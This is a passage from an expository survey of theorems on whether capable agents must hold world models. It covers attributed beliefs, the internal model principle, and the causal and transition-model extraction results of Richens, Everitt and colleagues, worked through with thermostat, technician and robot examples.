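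*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent earns rewards by acting on a state it can't see directly. An observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if the observer can assign consistent beliefs to the machine's states and the machine's actions are the best possible given those beliefs.

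Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. It takes one action when the number is below about 0.12 and another when it is above. An observer can read the number as the probability of one of two hidden states, and the actions are then the optimal solution to a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine never receives rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. The attributed beliefs may be false, since Biehl and Virgo require only that the machine's reasoning be consistent. In the 2025 theorem, by contrast, the attributed beliefs are true whenever the system is in *R*.

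### A Bayesian reading of the internal model principle

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, by the same four researchers, applies this approach to control theory. Baltieri and his co-authors define beliefs by inverting the principle's map from system states to controller states. The belief attached to a controller state is the set of all system states that map to it.

When the 12-hour clock reads 3, an observer can attribute to it the belief that the time is 3:00 or 15:00. An hour later it reads 4, and the attributed belief is that the time is 4:00 or 16:00. The beliefs stay consistent as the clock's reading and the actual time advance together.

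The attributed beliefs are limited, however. They change over time, but sensor readings don't affect them, because the principle assumes that the controller runs by itself once the error is zero. The attributed model is also less precise than the real dynamics, since it allows either 4:00 or 16:00 to follow 3:00. Beliefs attached to different controller states never overlap, because each system state maps to only one controller state.

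This result requires the controller to observe the plant completely, which few animals or robots can do with their surroundings. In the later theorem, Virgo and colleagues dropped that assumption, along with the assumptions that the controller stops reacting when it is on target and that the system reaches the target from every starting condition. The thermostat meets the weaker conditions, although its sensor can't distinguish 18 °C from 20 °C and its next state depends on each reading.

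### Many observers, many beliefs

An observer has to choose which part of the world to treat as the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is doing it. The last choice is the choice of *R*, and there is often more than one option.

| Pairs in *R* | Belief while on | Belief while off |
|---|---|---|
| (on, 20), (off, 22) | 20 °C | 22 °C |
| (on, 18), (on, 20), (off, 22) | 18 or 20 °C | 22 °C |
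| (on, 18), (on, 20), (off, 20), (off, 22) | 18 or 20 °C | 20 or 22 °C |

All three sets are closed and good, so one thermostat, in one room and with one goal, has three consistent sets of beliefs. Virgo and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which one is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended.

The observer could also treat the room as the agent, because the definitions treat the room and the thermostat alike except for the order of events within a step. With the second set in the table, a room at 22 °C would "believe" that the heater is off, and a room at 18 or 20 °C would "believe" that it is on. These beliefs are more precise than the thermostat's.

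The claim that every good regulator has a model can therefore be true even of a regulator that represents nothing internally. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between reading the good regulator idea as a way of describing an organism's behaviour and reading it as a claim about how the organism works inside. Virgo and colleagues have proved a version of the idea as a description of behaviour, but the claim about internal workings needs evidence from inside the organism.

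Philosophers have long faced a similar problem with interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains as the view that something has beliefs if an observer can suitably interpret it as having them. Some versions would give beliefs to thermometers. Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" inspired the work on attributed beliefs, avoids this by requiring that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because the rule "on unless the last reading was 22 °C" already predicts everything it does. Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave Dennett's condition out of their definition, which tests for consistency instead of better prediction.

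### Are the patterns real?

Virgo and colleagues reply that the observer's choice isn't arbitrary. Borrowing a phrase from Dennett, they argue that the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are a "real" property of the system.

The mathematics partly supports them. No observer can choose a regulating set that contains only (on, 18) and (on, 20), because the second pair leads to (off, 22). The beliefs must also update correctly after every reading they treat as possible, including readings that never come. This makes such beliefs harder to find than the mappings in the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes those arguments as targeting definitions of computation that put minimal requirements on the mapping between a model and a physical system.

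The constraint is even tighter with probabilities. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that if a finite machine has some chance of going from any state to any other after any input, an observer can attribute only trivial beliefs to it. Bayes' rule determines the next belief from the current belief and the input, so two states that can both follow from the same state and input must carry the same belief. If every state can follow, every state carries the same belief. An example would be a thermostat with a contact so loose that it might end up on or off after any reading.

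So an observer can't attribute just any beliefs to a machine, but the doorstop's regulating set is as real as the detective's. The reply shows that there are facts about which interpretations fit, but leaves open whether any of them describes something the regulator uses. The pattern is also a property of the regulator and its environment together, since the thermostat's *R* depends as much on how the room warms and cools as on the switch.

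### What a measure of non-triviality would have to add

Virgo and colleagues suggest that numerical measures might show some interpretations to be better than others, but they don't propose a specific measure. An obvious first one to try is how much the beliefs vary with the agent's state, which would give the doorstop a score of zero.

A measure would also have to check whether readings from the environment change the beliefs. Suppose we replace the thermostat with a timer that switches the heater on and off on alternate steps. If the timer starts in the "on" state with the room at 20 °C, the timer and room alternate between (on, 20) and (off, 22) forever. The timer is therefore a good regulator, and its state always reveals the room's exact temperature, although it has no sensor.

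A measure would also have to check whether those changes contribute to success. A thermometer tracks the temperature better than the thermostat does, but it controls nothing. One test is to hold the agent's state fixed and see whether regulation fails. It does fail in this room, because a heater stuck on leaves the room at 22 °C with the heater on, and one stuck off leaves it at 18 °C with the heater off. The timer also passes this test, so a measure would need both checks.

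To satisfy Dennett, the measure would also have to compare the belief-based description with simpler ones. Researchers have tried this with goal-based descriptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", but they tested their method only in small grid worlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a score based on how useful a goal is for predicting what a system does. Neither method was designed to measure how much a system's beliefs depend on its surroundings.

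*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that scores for goal-directedness can't be objective, because they measure only how well a formal model fits a system. The same would be true of a score for attributed beliefs. It could rank the detective above the doorstop, but only after someone had decided where the agent ends and what it is trying to do.

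## Agents that adapt to changed environments must learn causal models

The theorem about attributed beliefs requires an agent to succeed in one environment, whose rules the observer already knows. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires the agent to do well after any of a huge range of changes to its environment. It proves that an outsider who sees how such an agent's choices vary with the changes can compute what causes what in the environment, and with what probabilities. The agent therefore has a causal model in the extractable sense.

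### Causes and interventions

Suppose a firm keeps a machine in a locked room and logs its condition every morning.

| | Fan running | Fan stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine cool** | 76% | 4% |
| **Machine hot** | 4% | 16% |

Heat and a stopped fan tend to occur together, but we can't tell why from the log. A stopped fan might make the machine overheat, or overheating might make the fan stop. The table would look the same if we swapped the two variables, so a longer log wouldn't help.

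The two explanations lead to different predictions if an engineer heats the machine herself. If heat stops the fan, she will find the fan stopped on 80% of the mornings when she does this (16 in 20). If the stopped fan causes the heat, heating the machine won't affect the fan, and she will find it stopped on the usual 20% of mornings.

A causal Bayesian network captures this difference. It is a graph with arrows from causes to their direct effects and no loops, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of any combination. If heat stops the fan, for example,

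*P*(hot and stopped) = *P*(hot) × *P*(stopped | hot) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

To predict the result of an intervention, we drop the factor for the variable that the engineer sets and keep the others. When she heats the machine, we drop *P*(hot), and the fan has stopped with probability 0.8. If the arrow instead points from "stopped" to "hot", the factors are *P*(stopped) and *P*(hot | stopped). We then drop only the second, so the probability of a stopped fan stays at 0.2.

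### Shifts as interventions

Richens and Everitt represent a distributional shift as an intervention. They use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. A variable with two values has four such rules: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or swap the values. "Stop the fan whenever the machine is hot" isn't local, because it changes the fan based on the machine's temperature. The rule would create a causal loop if stopping the fan caused the heat, so nobody could apply it without first knowing which variable causes the other.

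A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. The engineer might roll a die and heat the machine only if she gets a six. Some changes are not interventions in this sense, such as adding a new variable to the environment or recording only some of the cases.

An influence diagram adds the agent to the network. It has a decision, which the agent makes after seeing some of the variables, and a utility, which is the agent's payoff. Richens and Everitt consider diagrams with one decision and one utility.

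### The three theorems

The two necessity theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- The agent's decision affects its payoff but nothing else on which the payoff depends.
- No single policy is best in every possible version of the environment.
- The variables include every common cause of two or more of the others, though the agent needn't observe them all.
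- The agent responds to every mixture of local interventions, and to the hiding of any of its inputs, after someone tells it which change has occurred.
- The outsider knows what the variables are and how the payoff depends on them.

In almost all environments, an optimal agent's policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly (**Theorem 1**).

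**Theorem 2** allows the agent to make mistakes, provided its regret, measured as a difference, is at most δ after every shift. The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model, in which no probability is wrong by more than γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The model's graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

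**Theorem 3** is the converse. Anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy for any payoff that depends on the model's variables, under any shift that leaves the graph free of loops. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

Richens and Everitt describe the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It excludes trivial models, because an agent that responded to every shift in the same way would sometimes fail. But the agent must meet a far higher standard than in Conant and Ashby's theorem, doing well in every altered environment and not just on average.

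*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) places the model on the second of Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge. An agent can use it to answer questions about interventions, but not counterfactual questions, such as whether the fan would have kept running yesterday if the machine had stayed cool.

### Reading a probability from a guess

Suppose the firm pays a technician £1 whenever she correctly guesses, without seeing the machine, whether it is hot. Let *X* = 1 if it is hot, with *P*(*X* = 1) = 0.2. An outsider knows how the firm pays her but not this probability.

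The outsider has the engineer heat the machine with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. The technician knows *q* but not whether the heater is on. The chance that the machine is hot is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2.

| *q* | Chance that the machine is hot | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | cool |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | cool |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | hot |

The outsider sees only the guesses, but can try different values of *q* until finding the point where the best guess flips. By halving the range each time, ten trials locate it to within a thousandth. (Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws *q* at random many times instead and counts how often each decision comes up.) At the flip, the two guesses are equally good, so for an unknown probability *p*,

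*q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = ½, and therefore *p* = (½ − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.375, this gives *p* = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2, the probability that the outsider wanted.

Mixing is essential because if the engineer only ever left the machine alone or heated it, the technician would say "cool" and then "hot", which would show only that *p* is below one half.

### Finding the direction of an arrow

Now suppose the technician fills in a card each morning with two guesses, one about the machine and one about the fan, and earns £1 for each correct guess. Filling in the card is a single decision with four options.

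The outsider first has the engineer stop the fan with probability *q* and finds the value of *q* at which the guess flips. The fan has stopped on 20% of ordinary mornings, so the flip point is again 0.375. The outsider then repeats the test while the engineer forces the machine to stay cool.

If heat stops the fan, keeping the machine cool lowers the chance of a stopped fan to 0.05 (4 in 80), and the flip point moves to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.474. If instead a stopped fan causes the heat, cooling the machine has no effect on the fan and the flip point does not move. The same test works with the roles of heat and fan reversed.

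| Flip point | If heat stops the fan | If the stopped fan causes heat |
|---|---|---|
| **Fan guess, machine kept cool** | 0.474 | 0.375 |
| **Machine guess, fan kept running** | 0.375 | 0.474 |

If neither flip point moved, something else, such as a power surge, would have to cause both problems. The theorem requires the surge to be one of the variables, so the outsider would test for its effects too.

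In the general proof, the outsider first finds the probabilities for variables that affect the payoff directly, then for their causes, and so on. At each stage, interventions fix everything except one chain of causes leading to the payoff or to something the agent observes, so each flip point has to determine only one unknown probability. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* uses the same idea to explain the theorem intuitively: to control the payoff despite disturbances, an agent has to account for what affects it, then for what affects those things, and so on.

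The technician can't learn from the log alone which of the two explanations is correct. Suppose the engineer heats the machine and she must guess whether the fan has stopped. The chance is 80% under one explanation and 20% under the other. If she always gives the same answer, she loses an average of 60p under one of them. Tossing a coin loses her an average of 30p under either, and no training method that uses only the log could do better in both cases. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that learning to cope with such shifts involves a hidden problem of causal discovery, which the training data must be rich enough to solve. By contrast, Richens and colleagues note that coping with new goals in a fixed environment doesn't require knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

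### Agents that make mistakes

If the technician's regret can be as high as 2p, she may change her guess about the machine anywhere between *q* = 0.3625 and *q* = 0.3875, because in this range the two guesses differ in value by at most 2p. The outsider's estimate of *p* could then be anything from 0.184 to 0.216. With a regret of up to 8p, she may change her guess anywhere between *q* = 0.325 and *q* = 0.425, and the estimate could be anything from 0.13 to 0.26. Quadrupling the regret roughly quadruples the worst error, as Theorem 2 predicts.

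Weak arrows can be missed entirely. Suppose heating the machine raised the chance of a stopped fan only from 18% to 20%. The flip points would be 0.390 and 0.375, and a regret of 8p would easily hide the difference.

Richens and Everitt tested the extraction method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two binary hidden variables, an arrow between them in a random direction, and a decision between two options. They computed the best policy in each environment, then degraded it by making the simulated agent choose between the options at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. An algorithm had to recover the arrow and the joint probabilities of the hidden variables using only the agent's decisions under interventions.

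The algorithm found the right arrow in about 90% of environments, even with a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between the two options before any shift. Guessing would have found it in half. Errors in both the arrows and the probabilities rose with regret, but apparently less than proportionally.

This tests the extraction method but not what an agent has learned, because the researchers calculated the policies from the true environment. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out. If a technician with a permitted regret of 8p tossed a coin whenever *q* was between 0.325 and 0.425, then over many trials the outsider would still put her flip point at 0.375. If she always said "cool" in this range, the outsider would put it at 0.425 and estimate *p* as 0.13. Real agents may well have consistent biases like this.

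### What the agent has learned

Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that anyone with the policy could use it to answer the same causal questions as the model. The agent itself need not answer those questions or use a causal model to decide what to do.

The technician, for example, might have a note taped to her desk: "Say hot if *q* is above 0.375." The note contains the probability 0.2 in the sense that the outsider can calculate it from the note and the firm's pay rules. But the technician may never have heard of that number, and someone else may have written the note. With more variables she would need a longer set of rules, but the same point would apply. Richens and Everitt cite an example of a model in the used-representation sense, a network that others had trained to predict legal moves in the board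 game Othello. When experimenters altered its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. That is evidence about one network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that other agents work the same way.

Whether the agent has *learned* the model also depends on how it adapts. The proofs specify only which policy the agent ends up with after each shift, not what data it used. Suppose the technician knows nothing about the machine, but after every change she tries both guesses for a few months and keeps whichever earned more. She too would switch guesses near 0.375, and the outsider could again recover 0.2. But she had no causal model before the change, and she got each answer from new experience with the machine.

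Richens and Everitt's conclusion applies only to agents that adapt without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a known treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions, so must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases are related to symptoms. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same definition of an agent, a map from shifts in the environment to policies, to ask whether developers can extract what an AI system knows.

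### Known and unknown shifts

The theorem also applies to agents that are not told which shift has occurred, which may seem more realistic than assuming they are told. Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs when told is also needed when it is not. If an agent can cope without being told, we can tell it and let it ignore the information, and the theorem then applies because its regret is unchanged.

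The argument is valid, but it covers fewer agents than it seems to. By assumption, no single policy is best everywhere, so an agent without information about the shift can't achieve low regret in every case unless it detects the change from what it observes. Richens and Everitt allow for this too, as long as the agent then meets the regret bound. But the longer the agent needs to observe the changed environment, the more it resembles the technician who relearns everything by trial and error, and the less we can conclude about what it knew beforehand.

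Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that must infer from their own experience how their environment has changed. They consider two environments in which an agent reaches the same situation with the same goal but needs different actions. They prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory in that situation must differ between the two environments.

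For example, suppose the agent always reaches the situation, a wrong action there costs £1, and the agent loses at most 10p on average in each environment. If we ignore discounting of future rewards, the distribution of its memory states must differ between the environments by at least 0.8 in total variation, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

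### How many shifts the agent must handle

An environment with ten two-valued variables has 4¹⁰ (more than a million) combinations of local interventions and infinitely many mixtures of them. Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the agent performs well under all of these, including many that would never happen in practice.

People don't meet this standard. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that humans often act successfully on incomplete and approximate causal models, and that model-free reinforcement learning can produce adaptive behaviour with no explicit model. The theorem doesn't cover agents that handle only the shifts they are likely to meet, so neither observation contradicts it.

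Richens and Everitt expect that such agents still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. The technician shows how this could work. Suppose she copes with any intervention on the machine's temperature but none on the fan. The engineer heats the machine with probability *q* and otherwise keeps it cool. If heat stops the fan, the technician's guess about the fan flips at *q* = 0.6. If the arrow points the other way, it never flips. So the outsider learns the direction of the arrow. But the flip gives only one equation for two unknowns, the chance of a stopped fan when the machine is hot and when it is cool:

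0.6 × *P*(stopped | hot) + 0.4 × *P*(stopped | cool) = 0.5.

The true values, 0.8 and 0.05, satisfy it, but so do 0.7 and 0.2. No other mixture of interventions on the temperature alone would distinguish these two pairs, because the guess always flips when the probability that the machine is hot is 0.6.

Yamin and colleagues' result needs as few as two environments, but it establishes much less. The agent's memory could distinguish the two environments without recording how either works. If the same action is good enough in both, the agent needn't distinguish them. Yamin and colleagues can recover how actions affect the next state only by adding goals that test one-step predictions and assuming that the agent's memory contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve those goals.

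The sufficiency half extends more easily to unknown shifts. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a planner that already has a causal model tracks the probabilities of both the current state and the shift, and uses them to choose its actions.

### Known payoffs and exceptional environments

The outsider needs to know the payoffs because different combinations of probabilities and payoffs can lead to the same guess. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also introduces the theorem with an agent whose utility is known and that chooses between two medical treatments.

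Suppose the firm pays the technician £3 for correctly saying "hot" but only £1 for correctly saying "cool". She should now say "hot" whenever the chance that the machine is hot is above 0.25, so her guess flips at *q* = 0.0625. An outsider who thought that either correct guess paid £1 would conclude that the machine is hot on 47% of ordinary mornings.

In this game the outsider could avoid the mistake with another test. If the engineer forces the machine to be hot with probability *r* and cold otherwise, the outsider knows the probability that it is hot. The technician's guess switches at *r* = 0.25, so the outsider can infer that a correct guess of "hot" pays three times as much as a correct guess of "cold". Knowing the payoffs in advance may therefore matter less than being able to intervene freely.

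The theorem holds for "almost all environments", meaning that if someone drew an environment's probabilities and payoffs at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting one where the theorem fails would be zero. In Richens and Everitt's example of a failure, a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average. No optimal choice depends on such a variable, so nobody can learn about it from the agent's choices.

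But some exceptions are common in practice, because people don't design payoffs at random. If the firm adds a bonus to the technician's pay that depends on its annual profit, the profit affects her payoff but not which guess is best, so her guesses reveal nothing about profits, however good they are. Environments close to an exception are also a problem when the agent is imperfect. If a correct guess about the fan earned 1p instead of £1, a technician with a permitted regret of 8p could ignore the fan completely. Theorem 2 still holds here, but the errors become small only when regret is much lower.

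### Actions that change the environment

The theorems assume that an agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, just as the technician's guess doesn't affect the machine. Most agents do affect their environments. A robot moves things, for example, and a driver affects traffic. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such cases, because they had made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *An Illustrated Summary* describes the assumption as a major restriction.

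Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it for optimal agents in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. In one of their examples, the agent's decision affects a variable *B*, which may affect another variable *A*, and the agent is rewarded if its decision matches *A*. When an intervention fixes *B*, the decision can no longer influence *A* through it, so the problem becomes a guessing game like the technician's. With *B* fixed at 0, the best decision flips when a further intervention sets *A* to 1 with probability 2/7, so by the earlier formula *A* is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. Fixing *B* at 1 instead lowers the probability that *A* is 0 to 0.1, so *B* is a cause of *A*.

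However, the extension works only if the outsider already knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and all the associated probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan also describe an AI system that controls a sprinkler and earns a reward if the grass is wet, less a penalty for using water. Their algorithm could recover how the chance of rain depends on the month. But the outsider would already need to know the chance that the sprinkler wets the grass, which is what one would most expect a competent sprinkler controller to have learned.

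The outsider has to supply less information when the agent acts repeatedly. Ceriscioli and Mohan take two consecutive time steps, treat the earlier decision as another variable in the environment, and study the agent's later decision. They can then recover how an action affects the next state, so the outsider has to supply only the effects that occur within the same step. This works if the environment's rules stay the same over time. If the rules change, two consecutive steps may give a misleading picture. For example, on a farm where rain has already soaked the soil, irrigation would seem to have no effect on soil moisture, although it would have a large effect in the dry season.

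Their later conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

The workshop paper leaves agents with bounded regret to further work. Even from a perfect agent, extraction may be impractical, because the worst-case running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 binary variables, their formula includes a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

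## Agents that achieve many multi-step goals must learn transition probabilities

Richens and colleagues showed in 2025 that if an agent does well at every goal up to a certain length, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. The agent therefore has a model in the extractable sense. An outsider can work out these probabilities by changing the agent's goal while the environment stays the same. In the technician's guessing game, the outsider instead had an engineer interfere with the machine, and worked out how often it was hot by noting when the technician's guess flipped.

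### Environments, goals and agents

The theorem applies to finite, fully observed environments with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, even if this takes many steps and depends on chance. This requirement excludes irreversible accidents, so the theorem doesn't cover a cleaning robot that can fall downstairs and can't get back up.

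The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually, with no deadline. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting sub-goals in sequence and by joining sequences with "or". In one of their examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Two sequences satisfy this goal, one for each order. Each has three sub-goals, so the goal depth is 3. A sequence fails permanently if it requires something to happen at the next step and it doesn't.

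The agent chooses each action based on its goal and everything that has happened so far, and it never randomises. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

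### Reading a probability from a choice of goals

Suppose there is a raised sill between the hall and the kitchen. When the robot drives at it from the hall, it gets into the kitchen with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays in the hall. An outsider who doesn't know this probability picks a number *r* and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- beep now, then get over the sill on at most *r* of the next 10 attempts; or
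- flash a lamp now, then get over the sill on more than *r* of the next 10 attempts.

The robot can take any amount of time to return to the sill between attempts. Its first action commits it to one alternative, because it can't beep and flash in the same step.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | flash |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
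| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep |

An optimal robot flashes when *r* is 2 and beeps when *r* is 3. It would switch at this point only if the true probability were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the outsider can infer that the probability lies in that range. Dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3.

The outsider needs to see only the robot's first action for each value of *r*. The robot chooses that action before making any attempts, so it can't find the answer by trial and error after receiving the goal.

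A goal with *m* attempts has a depth of 2*m* + 1, because the beep or flash is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two more, driving at the sill and ending up in the required place. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The outsider can halve the range with each question instead of trying every *r*, which finds the switch among 500 attempts in about nine questions. To recover the whole model, the outsider repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

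### How mistakes blur the estimate

A robot that makes mistakes may switch at the wrong value of *r*, but only within limits. The proof finds these limits as follows, where *p* is the true probability and *X* is the number of successful crossings in *m* attempts:

1. The best possible chance of achieving "at most *r*" is *P*(*X* ≤ *r*). The robot can always get back to the sill, and each attempt then succeeds with probability *p* whatever it did earlier.
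2. If the robot beeps, *P*(*X* ≤ *r*) must be at least 1 − δ times *P*(*X* > *r*). The two chances add up to 1, so *P*(*X* ≤ *r*) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If it flashes, the same is true of *P*(*X* > *r*).
3. Let *k* be the first value of *r* at which the robot beeps. Then *P*(*X* ≤ *k*) and *P*(*X* ≥ *k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), so *k* can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution.
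4. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, turns this into a maximum distance between *k*/*m* and *p*.

Written in terms of the goal depth *n*, the error in the estimated probability is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth *n* | Attempts | δ | Largest possible error |
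|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

If δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. For an optimal agent (δ = 0), the error therefore shrinks as 1/*n*, but for an imperfect agent it eventually shrinks only as 1/√*n*. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that the 1/*n* term can't be improved in general, because goals of depth *n* can't distinguish probabilities that differ by much less than 1/*n*.

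### Why long horizons compensate for frequent failure

According to the table, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if its goals have enough steps. Such an agent must still avoid nearly hopeless alternatives, because choosing them would put its success rate below that level.

With δ = 0.9, the robot may choose any alternative whose chance of success is at least 1 in 11. Over 10 attempts at the sill, it could switch anywhere from *r* = 1 to *r* = 5, so the outsider's estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Over 500 attempts, the robot will get across about 150 times, so "at most 130" and "more than 170" are both very unlikely. The robot has to switch somewhere between *r* = 136 and *r* = 164, which puts the estimate between 0.27 and 0.33. The theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.06 of 0.3, because Chebyshev's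 inequality doesn't use the distribution's shape.

An agent that fails 90% of the time on long goals may still be very reliable at each step. Suppose the robot had a 1% chance of getting stuck in a corner forever after each attempt. It would complete 500 attempts less than 1% of the time, far too rarely to satisfy δ = 0.9. Its chance of getting stuck would have to be below about 0.46% per attempt. The theorem does show that an agent with a high failure rate must still learn the probabilities, but few agents that people would call unreliable meet its standard at a depth of 1,001.

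### Transitions too rare to learn

The bound limits the absolute error, so the relative error can be very large for rare transitions. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging a wheel each time it drives at the sill, and that someone repairs any damage afterwards. With 50 attempts, the chance of no damage is 95%, so "at most *r*" is the best choice even when *r* is 0, and the outsider records the probability of damage as zero.

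An optimal robot would make the same choices for any probability of damage below about 1.4%, so it can perform optimally on these goals without knowing whether damage happens once in 100 attempts or once in a million. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect success or limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. Such a model is enough for many purposes, but most accidents are rare transitions, and predicting them from an extracted model would require an agent that was competent at much longer goals.

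The bound is exactly zero for transitions that never happen or always happen (*p* = 0 or 1), because an agent with δ below 1 cannot choose an impossible alternative when the other is certain.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative at a goal depth of 1. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about short-sighted agents. The theorem shows that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, its policy places no limit on any individual transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

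Suppose the robot can either charge at the sill or creep over it, and its goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step. If it charges, the outsider learns only that charging is at least as likely to work as creeping. The chances of success might be 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.1. In the general proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, and the shared probability of reaching a given state can be anything from 0 to 1. So anything an optimal short-sighted agent does is compatible with every value of that probability.

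They describe this as showing that nobody can even partially determine the transition probabilities from such a policy. That is true of each probability taken alone, but the policy carries some information about how the probabilities compare, because a short-sighted agent has to know which action is better, though not how good it is. If the robot charges, for example, the outsider can rule out the combination of a 0.2 chance for charging and a 0.3 chance for creeping. Harwood and colleagues include this kind of information in the bits they count.

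The two theorems leave a gap, because the second covers goals for the next step but not a single goal with no deadline, such as eventually reaching the kitchen. The extraction procedure starts at a depth of 3, with one attempt, where an optimal agent's choice shows only whether the transition probability is above or below one half.

### Experiments with imperfect agents

Few real agents do reasonably well at every goal. If an agent excels at some goals of a given depth but fails others completely, δ is 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether extraction still works when only the agent's average regret is low.

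The researchers randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then extracted a model using a simpler version of the procedure and compared it with the true probabilities. Some of the mean errors were as follows.

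| Maximum depth of test goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed some goals completely at every depth, but the models extracted from agents with enough experience were fairly accurate. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average regret stayed within 4%. The models' mean error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of this depth, as the theorem's worst-case bound does.

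However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The extraction algorithm used only those actions, so the experiment fairly tests whether an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but it can't show that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

The table suggests that most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves. Increasing goal depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error, whereas quadrupling the agent's experience roughly halved it. With 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, an agent would see each pair 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, almost exactly the error the researchers found. The square-root pattern may therefore come more from how fast the agents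 learned than from the mechanism in the proof.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides evidence about model-free agents, using a different extraction method. It starts from an agent's Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each state. The Bellman equation relates an action's value to the values of the states that may follow, so someone who has the Q-values for several goals can try to work backwards to the transition probabilities.

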